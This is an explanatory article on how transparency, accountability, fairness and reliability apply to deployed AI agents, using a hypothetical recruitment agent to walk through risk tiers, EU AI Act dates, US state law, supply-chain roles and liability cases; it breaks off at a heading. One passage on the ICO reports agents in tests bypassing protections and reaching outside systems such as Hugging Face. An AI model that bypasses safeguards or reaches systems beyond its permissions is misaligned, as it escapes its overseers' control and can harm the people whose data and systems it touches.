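# Transparency, accountability, fairness and reliability in deployed AI agents: what is required and how it is checked

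## AI agents and the criteria they are held to

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using software tools, to reach a goal someone has set. While a chatbot can draft a rejection letter for a person to review, an agent can also send the letter and close the application in the employer's records before anyone has looked. Organisations already use agents for coding, customer service and routine office work, and governments, standards bodies and researchers want them to be transparent, accountable, fair and reliable. These four terms were in AI policy before such agents became common, and they don't by themselves specify what an organisation running an agent has to do.

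"Agentic AI" has no generally accepted definition. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, cites a February 2026 report by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) that collects about ten. The OECD's article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also applies it to single agents. When the term appears in a contract or policy, it is therefore worth checking which sense the drafters meant.

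### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical employer uses a recruitment agent to handle 2,000 applications a month. The agent questions candidates by chat, ranks them and books 400 interviews, so one applicant in five reaches a human interviewer if nobody is interviewed twice.

This agent is built around a model, here a large language model like those behind chatbots, which processes input and selects the next step. Instructions in ordinary language set its role and limits, such as ranking candidates against the job description and never discussing salary. Memory holds what the model will need later, such as an answer a candidate gave two days ago. Tools connect the model to other software: the applicant database, the chat window, the interviewers' calendars and the email system. Each request the agent makes to a tool is a tool call. Permissions determine what a tool call may do, so the agent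 can read a CV but not delete it.

In its May 2026 revision, IMDA added controls and logging to its list of an agent's core components, alongside the parts that make the agent work. The controls include access limits, automatic checks on the agent's behaviour and points where a person must give approval. The surrounding software logs each step the agent takes in a record called the action log.

US agencies, which now use "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people call AI, define agents similarly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an agent as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The scaffolding matters a good deal to employers, who can usually influence the instructions,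 permissions and log but probably cannot inspect a model that another company trained.

The research survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together in a loop. The agent observes the current state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory with the result and starts again, until some condition ends the loop. A run is one complete execution of a task, from instruction to result. In a run for one applicant, the recruitment agent might read the application, compare it with the job description, open a chat, ask about a missing certificate, record the answer, score the candidate, look up an interviewer's calendar, offer a time, write the booking and send a confirmation.

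### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is easy to confuse with its autonomy. The action space is everything the agent can do, given its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent decides how to reach its goal without a person's approval.

An agent's action space grows with the systems it can reach. IMDA distinguishes between tools confined to a sealed-off test environment, tools inside the organisation and tools that connect to outside services, and it separates permission to read from permission to write. Some agents operate a computer and browser directly and can do almost anything a person could do at the same machine.

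An agent's autonomy depends on how closely people are involved and on its instructions, which may prescribe a detailed procedure or let the agent decide how to proceed. At the highest level of human involvement on IMDA's scale, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next level, the agent needs approval at significant moments, such as before it writes to a database, and the person can take over at any time. With less involvement, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures. At the lowest level, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

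A recruitment agent that can email candidates, reject them and book interviews, but must wait for a recruiter's approval each time, has a wide action space and little autonomy. An agent that can only read applications and rank them, but needs no approval, has a small action space and a lot of autonomy. Its small action space does not guarantee small consequences. If recruiters only open the applications at the top of the list, the agent has in effect rejected everyone below.

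Action space and autonomy also have different remedies. An employer narrows the action space by withdrawing a permission, which needs little further work, but reduces autonomy by adding approvals, which take staff time every day. Two thousand applications a month is about 95 per working day, and reviewing each for five minutes would take one person about eight hours. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent actions becomes impractical at scale, and recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also warns that automation bias, people's tendency to trust what the machine proposes, can turn approval into a formality.

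### Where the four criteria come from

The criteria took their present form in spring 2019. On 8 April the High-Level Expert Group on AI, convened by the European Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which set out seven requirements. On 22 May ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which contains five principles. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. In July 2020 the expert group published a self-assessment checklist, an early attempt to turn its guidelines into steps that developers and users of AI could work through.

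In 2023 NIST followed with its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. In December 2026 NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026).

All three texts cover the same ground as the four criteria, but they divide it up differently.

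| | OECD | High-Level Expert Group on AI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A principle shared with explainability | A separate requirement, which includes traceability | One characteristic together with accountability |
| Accountability | A separate principle, which has included traceability since 2024 | A separate requirement, which includes auditability and redress | One characteristic together with transparency |
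| Fairness | Part of a principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | A requirement shared with diversity and non-discrimination | A separate characteristic, which includes managing harmful bias |
| Reliability | Falls under robustness, security and safety | Falls under technical robustness and safety | A characteristic shared with validity, and the base for all the others |
| Access to data | Privacy goes with fairness, security with robustness | Falls under privacy and data governance | Divided between privacy and security |

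The differences matter most when someone has to decide which criterion a piece of evidence belongs under. The recruitment agent's action log would count towards transparency under the European guidelines, because it makes decisions traceable, and towards accountability under the current OECD text. NIST avoids the choice by combining the two, reasoning that "accountability presupposes transparency". An employer that organises its evidence by what it has done (logged, disclosed, tested) can use one set of files for all three.

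Guidance specific to AI agents came later. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares how official documents define agentic systems, including guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the government of New South Wales and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In its framework, IMDA keeps the older principles and says that they "need to be translated in practice for agents".

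*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) introduced the Three-Pillar Model in January. Its pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, terms close to those in the older texts. Under the model, agents should gain autonomy in stages, as cars did in moving from cruise control to driverless operation. An agent should first assist a person who makes the decisions, then share the work, then act alone in a constrained setting under human review, and finally operate independently while people govern at the policy level. Each move to the next stage should depend on measured performance.

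In October, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposed practical mechanisms for each pillar. For transparency, it proposed records of an agent's whole life, from its initial permissions to its termination. For accountability, it proposed decision journals that link each action to its inputs, the policy in force and any human approval. For trustworthiness, it proposed approval thresholds and rules for passing a case to a person. The paper presents these mechanisms as the operational layer that broader instruments such as NIST's framework and the EU AI Act do not prescribe. That seems a fair description of the gap, but the paper supports its solution only by reasoning about the design. Its one worked case, an agent that answers customer email, is an illustration and involved no live deployment or empirical test.

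Cheng and colleagues also have no pillar for fairness, though they mention bias among the risks of agents, and Al-Refai and colleagues leave fairness out of their five dimensions. The omission is easier to understand in a survey of power grids, vehicles, computing facilities and communication networks. It would be serious in hiring, where an employer could adopt either scheme in full, with excellent logs and careful approvals, and never compare how often the agent selects men and women.

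### Why rules for advice need restating

The risks of AI agents are mostly familiar. IMDA points out that agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both, including bias and invented facts. Those weaknesses have different effects once the system can act.

An agent's mistakes can take effect immediately, whereas those of a system that only advises have no effect until a person acts on them. Cheng and colleagues give the examples of transferring funds and filing prescriptions. If the recruitment agent misreads a certificate and sends a rejection overnight, the candidate may have accepted another job by the time a recruiter notices. The OECD transparency principle includes giving people harmed by an AI system's output the information they need to challenge it. For an agent, that information is not a sufficient remedy, because someone must also be able to reverse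 what the agent did, and some actions cannot be reversed.

Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If booking an interview takes ten steps, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of going right, the whole booking goes right about 82 per cent of the time (0.98 to the tenth power), and about 73 of the 400 monthly bookings contain a fault. The actual success rate may be higher or lower, because an agent may correct an earlier error or build on it. Accuracy on single answers might be an adequate measure for an adviser, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent completes a whole task correctly.

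The EU AI Act assigns different duties to providers and deployers. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the employer is the deployer and the recruitment software company is the provider, but the model may come from a third firm and the calendar and email tools from others. IMDA warns that this spread of actors diffuses accountability. Under the OECD text, all "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active part in the system's life, are accountable according to their roles. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is accountable for what until the roles are written down.

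### The criteria as working practice

Transparency means disclosure and readable records. Candidates should know that they are chatting with an agent, and a recruiter should be able to follow afterwards what it did. NIST separates three questions: what happened, how the system reached a decision, and why, in terms that mean something to the user. A log can show what happened fairly well. Establishing why is harder, because a language model will readily produce a fluent reason for ranking one candidate above another, and that reason may have had nothing to do with the ranking. Al-Refai and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations that someone can test from ones that merely rationalise the outcome.

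Accountability needs both named people who answer for the agent and a log of its actions. Without the log, those people cannot reconstruct what the agent did, and the log is of little use unless someone is assigned to read it. Al-Refai and colleagues add engineering conditions, including logs that show any tampering, dated versions of the rules in force and a way for people to override the agent.

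The practical check for fairness is a routine bias test, which for the recruitment agent means regularly comparing outcomes across groups of applicants. This test is needed even when everyone means well because, as NIST stresses, bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Even if the selection rates of applicants who complete a chat interview are equal across groups, the interview is unfair if a blind applicant's screen reader cannot handle it.

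NIST adopts an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. For an agent, this means repeatable behaviour, so the same application should get much the same treatment on Monday and on Thursday. The period matters too, because the model, the instructions or the connected software may change after launch. Behaviour drift is a change over time in how a deployed agent behaves that nobody intended or approved. Agents need repeated checks because a test passed in January cannot reveal drift in June.

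Limits on data access come from privacy and security requirements, but they also support all four criteria. For example, an agent that can open only the applications for current vacancies has fewer ways to fail and leaves a shorter log to review. It is also easier to hold someone responsible for its actions, and the agent cannot rank people using any other records.

The practices can also conflict. A bias test requires data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, which a careful employer would keep from the agent. NIST says analysis can show how large such tradeoffs are but not how to resolve them, and asks only that organisations resolve them openly and give their reasons. A workable answer here is to store those details separately, where testers can read them but the agent cannot.

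## Deciding what a particular agent must satisfy

A tool that summarises internal meetings needs far less supporting evidence than an agent that ranks job applicants. To determine what a given agent must satisfy, an organisation can list the agents it uses, describe what each can do, score the risk, and then look up the binding and voluntary rules. The order matters because an organisation cannot classify an agent it has not listed, and the answers to the legal questions depend on facts in the description.

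### Listing and describing the agents

IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management, and recommends one central system that issues and tracks every agent's identity and permissions. Such a system will include the agents that the IT department sets up, but it may miss features that a supplier switches on in existing software and agents that staff install themselves. Staff might install OpenClaw, for example, an open-source assistant that people operate through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack and that was released with few security controls. An employer therefore has to ask its departments and suppliers what agents they are running.

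General-purpose assistants are harder to list. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. The HR department starts using it to summarise CVs and, in some cases, to compare candidates systematically. It is unclear whether the company now has a recruitment system under EU law, even though it never bought one. The list should therefore cover uses as well as products.

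The description of each agent should record what actions it can take, how autonomous it is, what data it can access and whom it affects. For legal purposes, it should also record where those people are, what purpose the provider states in its instructions and sales material, and when the provider first sold that type and model of system. Collecting these facts when signing a contract is easier than reconstructing them two years later.

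### Scoring the risk

IMDA assesses risk by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The harm is greater if the agent works in a field with little tolerance for error, handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Failure is more likely with greater autonomy, more complex tasks, exposure to untrusted outside material, and a supplier whose workings the organisation cannot see. IMDA sets no weights or thresholds for these factors, so each organisation needs its own scoring method.

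One of the framework's case studies supplies a simple method. Dayos, a business automation company, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that reads each internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on three questions:

- **Severity:** how bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
- **Reversibility:** can someone undo the action?
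- **Feasibility of human review:** is it realistic for a person to check each step?

The scores put 60 per cent of tickets in a bottom tier of minor, fully reversible jobs such as password resets. For these, the agent proposes a fix and the user who raised the ticket confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection of cases every two weeks. Another 30 per cent, including corrections to the links between business systems, are of moderate severity and only partly reversible. For these, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a remedy, which an engineer must approve. The remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes and new software releases, are severe and hard to reverse, and the agent takes no part in them.

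The method is useful because Dayos scored each kind of action separately. A single score for the whole agent would have forced Dayos either to supervise password resets or to automate security changes. However, there is little evidence that the tiers are in the right place. Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on, and the case study gives the time the change took (45 days) and the annual saving in licence fees ($121,000) but no error rates. The bottom tier is also debatable. An administrator can reverse a password reset, but if an impostor asked for it, nobody can recover the data they copied in the meantime, and the impostor would also have confirmed the fix.

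The same questions give the following result for the hypothetical recruitment agent, assuming 21 working days a month and a rejection for each of the 1,600 applicants who get no interview.

| Action | Severity of an error | Reversibility | Feasibility of human review | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about the vacancy | Usually low | Good, if someone notices | Poor at this volume | Automatic, with sample audits |
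| Booking an interview | Low to moderate | Good until the day itself | Good, at about 19 a day | Automatic, with the candidate confirming |
| Ranking applicants | High | Good only until recruiters act on it | Possible, but takes most of a person's day | Recruiters check the ranking, including people near the bottom |
| Sending a rejection | High | Poor | Possible, at about 76 a day | A recruiter approves |
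| Changing the selection criteria | High, for every applicant | Partial | Good, because it is rare | No permission for the agent |

If an action could have severe consequences and there are too many cases for people to check, that is a reason to withhold the action from the agent or slow the process down. An organisation in a hurry may misuse the question about human review by treating the number of cases as a reason to drop the check.

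MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, instead grades whole agents on five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, what data it can draw on and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels need only a light approval process, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Those higher up go to enterprise architecture reviewers and, where appropriate, for testing. MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and will not enable those levels until the software is in place.

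A company with hundreds of agents can combine the two approaches, using levels like MSD's to decide how much scrutiny each agent gets before launch and tiers like Dayos's to decide what it may do afterwards. Neither approach determines an agent's legal position. An agent that only ranks applications might score low on agency, but it is still a high-risk system in the EU.

### The recruitment agent under EU law

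The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Most of these are either safety components of regulated products or systems with a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its documents and marketing. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere.

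The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the part of the draft on listed uses, contains an example close to the recruitment agent. The Commission classes as high-risk a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers in an online assessment and produces a ranking that determines who gets an interview. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but it is hard to read the Act as excluding the ranking of applicants from recruitment.

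A recruitment system is still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in any case. The Act does let a provider exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a standard format. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where the employer can look it up. But a provider cannot exempt a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's likely performance at work, which clearly includes scoring candidates for suitability.

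Dividing the work between a ranking agent and a booking agent would not avoid high-risk classification, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A separate booking tool might still be exempt if it received only the names of people recruiters had already chosen.

High-risk systems will have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements overlap heavily with the four criteria. Once they take effect, much of what is now good practice for the recruitment agent will be required by law.

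### The new dates, and agents that keep changing

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Some parts of the Act already apply to the employer. It has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, so an employer should carefully check any feature marketed as reading candidates' feelings from video. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

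The high-risk rules will apply to systems on the market before 2 December 2027 only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on. Each type and model counts as on the market once its first unit is sold. If the software company sold its first copy of the recruitment agent in 2026, the exemption also covers a copy of the same design that an employer buys in 2028. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

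The exemption suits software that stays the same for years, but agents rarely do. Providers replace the underlying model, rewrite instructions and connect new tools, sometimes every few weeks. Whether such an update ends the exemption depends on the meaning of "significant". Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

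CERRE works through this test for a hiring tool. In its clearest case, a retailer takes a system built to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs, uses it for internal promotions as well, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. That is likely to be a substantial modification. CERRE then varies the story:

- The retailer applies the tool to all its vacancies, with no new data or functions.
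- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift results between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer version that is significantly more or less accurate.

CERRE finds no certain answer to any of these and asks the Commission for guidance, which is in preparation. It had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in easy updates, but the wording of the Act seems to justify its uncertainty. The third variation is the most awkward for employers, because a recruiter could make the change in an afternoon without thinking of it as a modification. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

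For a system sold after the new date, the provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing planned changes in the conformity assessment. The Act expressly allows this for systems that keep learning in use, and their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. An agent launched in 2026 will probably have had no such assessment, because none was required, and so has no list of foreseen changes. On a strict reading, every later update that affects compliance would then be unforeseen. A court or the Commission may be more generous, but it would be unwise to plan on it.

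Updating one component can also affect others. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and others use that estimate to set drug doses and alarm thresholds. A routine improvement to the first system can make the others perform worse, even though they haven't changed. Similarly, a new version of the recruitment agent's CV reader could extract job titles differently and so change the ranking.

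An employer with a frequently updated agent should therefore expect to lose the exemption soon after 2 December 2027 and prepare for that date as if it had no exemption. In the meantime, to be able to show that the design has stayed the same, it needs a dated record of every change to the model, instructions, tools, settings and approval rules, including changes the provider makes. Refusing updates to keep the exemption would be unwise, because some of them will fix security flaws or bias.

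### Whether the delay was justified

The main argument for the delay is that the standards and guidance needed for compliance were not ready. Harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones, and a provider that follows them is presumed to conform. Without them, each provider would have had to decide for itself what counts as, for example, adequate accuracy. In the recitals to the amending regulation, the European Union cites late standards, late guidance and national authorities that member states had not yet set up, and concludes that the original date would have raised costs without justification. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission's draft guidance on classification was first due in February 2026 and appeared on 19 May.

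Industry welcomed the new dates, according to ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm William Fry, observes that in the same week that the deadlines moved, businesses got the rigorous guidance they had been asking for.

One argument against the delay is that the recruitment agent will process 32,000 applications over the extra sixteen months without the Act's high-risk safeguards for applicants. EU equality law already covers access to employment, but applicants who suspect discrimination will find it harder to prove without the documentation the Act would have required. The exemption for existing systems makes this worse because it rewards providers for releasing a product before December 2027 and then leaving its design unchanged.

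The delay was also broader than its main justification supports. Without standards, a provider could not easily prove that its system conformed. But the delay covers deployers' duties too, and missing standards are a weaker reason to postpone an employer's duty to assign a competent person to oversee the system. Deployers' duties are not wholly separable from providers', since deployers depend on providers for instructions and technical information, but some of them could have started on time.

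The same problem may return. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and guidance, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text set fixed dates instead. Fixed dates help employers plan, but if the standards are still missing in late 2027, either the duties will apply without them or legislators will have to delay the duties again. On balance, postponing the duties for providers was reasonable, but the blanket delay for deployers and the open-ended exemption for older designs are harder to defend.

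### Singapore's voluntary framework

Employers who want to act before the law requires it can work from Singapore's framework, the most detailed official guidance on agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and it has four parts.

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, then limits the agent's tools, data and autonomy. Some tasks are better served by ordinary software that follows fixed rules.
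2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It divides responsibilities among its own teams and its suppliers, and chooses the points at which a person must approve an action.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** It builds in safeguards during development, tests the agent before launch, introduces it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells users what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what remains their own job, and trains staff so that they keep the skills to do the work and to supervise it.

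The parts form a cycle. If monitoring finds an anomaly in the recruitment agent's bookings, the employer should return to the first part and reconsider the agent's limits. IMDA accepts that some risk will remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

The framework lists what an employer should consider and gives examples, but it has no pass mark, so two organisations could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. Its case studies describe what companies have set up but seldom measure whether it worked. But the framework does cover problems specific to agents, such as permissions and approval points, that the EU's general requirements leave to interpretation. An employer preparing for December 2027 could reasonably use it to organise the work.

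### American rules and international standards

The United States has no general federal law on AI in hiring, so an employer there has to check the laws where its applicants live. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people, including hiring. It is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

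The new law is much narrower. It drops the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It mostly requires notice, record-keeping and human review. Some of the detail depends on rules that the state's attorney general must complete before the law takes effect (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). An employer could therefore comply with Colorado's AI law without testing its agent for bias, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

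In California, Civil Rights Council regulations in force since 1 October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems that screen or rank applicants. Larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring also have until 1 January 2027 to comply with separate regulations from the state's privacy agency. These privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an agent may fall outside them if a recruiter understands its output, considers other information and has authority to overrule it. In the EU, having such a recruiter would not change the system's classification. New York City also has a bias audit law.

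NIST's guidance is voluntary. Besides revising its risk management framework, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage secure agents that can work with one another's systems. An employer can base its controls on the resulting guidance or require it in a contract, but the guidance does not replace state law.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is also voluntary. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and outside bodies can certify an organisation against it. Colorado's 2024 law would have made following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 part of a defence, but the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) notes that the replacement law contains no such defence. A certificate is still useful when choosing a supplier, but it covers the supplier's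 management system, so a certified supplier can still sell an agent that ranks people badly.

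## Naming who answers for what the agent does

The rules that apply to the recruitment agent put duties on people and organisations, not on the agent itself. An employer still has to establish which company controls each part of the agent, and decide which of its own staff set the agent's limits, approve consequential actions and answer complaints.

### Six roles and one rejected candidate

IMDA describes six roles in an AI agent's supply chain, and one company can hold several of them. For the recruitment agent, it is sensible to make each party responsible for what it can change.

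| Role | In the example | What it can reasonably answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The firm whose language model the agent uses | The model's general behaviour, its known weaknesses and notice of new versions |
| Platform provider | The cloud service that runs the agent | Security of the service and separation of customers' data |
| Tool supplier | The makers of the calendar and email connections | What each tool does in response to a tool call |
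| Provider | The recruitment software company | The agent's design, testing, instructions for use and repairs |
| Deployer | The employer | The decision to use the agent, its settings, human oversight and the treatment of applicants |
| User | The recruiters | Checking the agent's output and reporting faults |

Many faults involve several parties. Suppose the calendar tool returns an error, the agent takes it to mean that no interviews are left, and a strong candidate gets a rejection. The tool supplier's error message was unclear, the provider built an agent that misread it, and the employer let the rejection go out unchecked. IMDA holds that the organisation deploying the agent and the people overseeing it remain accountable for what it does. This suits the candidate, who knows the employer but has probably never heard of the tool supplier.

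According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) doubts that end users can always take responsibility for governing an agent, so suppliers may have to build in strong controls before anyone deploys it.

### The defence that the software did it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable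 care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information. Still, the reasoning seems at least as strong for an agent that acts, because a company has to choose to give it that power.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the provider's liability. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for jobs at other companies. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the claim to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, in the older legal sense of a party that acts on another's behalf. The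 term refers here to the company, not its software. Mondaq's *California Federal Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* summarises her reasoning that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and that the company it delegates to can be liable as well.

*Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* recounts an example in which an employer's software screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The developer intended this, but the employer did not. Unless the law covers the developer, those applicants may have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination.

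In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action over alleged age discrimination. Applicants aged 40 and over could join until 7 March 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law, even for people outside California applying for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a disability claim about "proxy indicators", such as gaps in a work history. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions. In July the court refused it an immediate appeal on the age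 claims, according to the case tracker Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. At that point no court had decided whether the software discriminated, so the case shows only that a provider may have to defend itself against such claims.

In January 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in *Data protection and privacy risks* that AI agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. On 8 October it disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying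 that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The governance adviser Neely (2026) points out in *AI agents* that the ICO was making enquiries and had found nobody in breach.

### Whether existing law is enough

Neely argues that most harm from agents falls under existing law, and that executives should name an accountable owner for each agent now rather than wait for a new framework. The cases above support this, since neither the Canadian tribunal nor Judge Lin needed a statute about AI to treat a company as answerable for its software. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by four UK regulators including the ICO, covers how existing rules apply to personal agents, such as one a candidate might use to apply for jobs.

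The law is less clear about which company must answer for what an agent does. UK data protection law puts the main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It may be hard to say who that is when an agent chooses its own steps, using a provider's design and an employer's settings. The ICO asked about this in a call for evidence that closed on 20 November and will feed into a statutory code, according to Rijo's (2026) *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* also lists roles and responsibilities across supply chains among the problems that organisations reported to ministers.

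Proof is a bigger obstacle for applicants. Claims Journal cites surveys finding that more than 80 per cent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation, possibly because many applicants don't know that software screened them. Those who do sue may not get the evidence. Law360 reports that on 1 June 2026 a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so Workday does not have to hand it over.

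On this evidence, most cases do not seem to need a special liability rule for agents, since courts can already reject the defence that the software did it. The gaps are in dividing responsibility between companies and in proving what happened. Duties to disclose and keep records would help more with both than a special liability rule would, and an employer can create some of these duties by contract.

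### What to settle by contract

IMDA advises deployers to check that a supplier's terms cover security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the terms leave gaps. For agents, it also advises them to look for access keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent, logs of tool calls, and disclosure of what the agent can do and how it handles data. If the supplier can't offer these, the deployer can choose another product or keep sensitive data away from this one.

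The employer in the example should also settle some points that are specific to hiring:

- **Changes:** the provider gives notice before it changes the model, instructions or tools.
- **Evidence:** the employer can copy the action log and receives bias test results that it may show to a regulator or court.
- **Complaints:** the provider helps to explain and reverse a disputed decision within a set number of days.
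- **Emergencies:** both sides know who can stop the agent at night or at a weekend.
- **Losses:** the contract states who pays if an applicant wins a claim.

The second point matters more after the privilege ruling, because the employer may be unable to use bias tests in its own defence if the provider's lawyers commissioned the only ones. A provider's promise to reimburse the employer for losses doesn't normally stop an applicant from suing the employer. Small employers may have to accept a provider's standard terms, in which case their main remaining choice is how much to let the agent do.

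### The register entry

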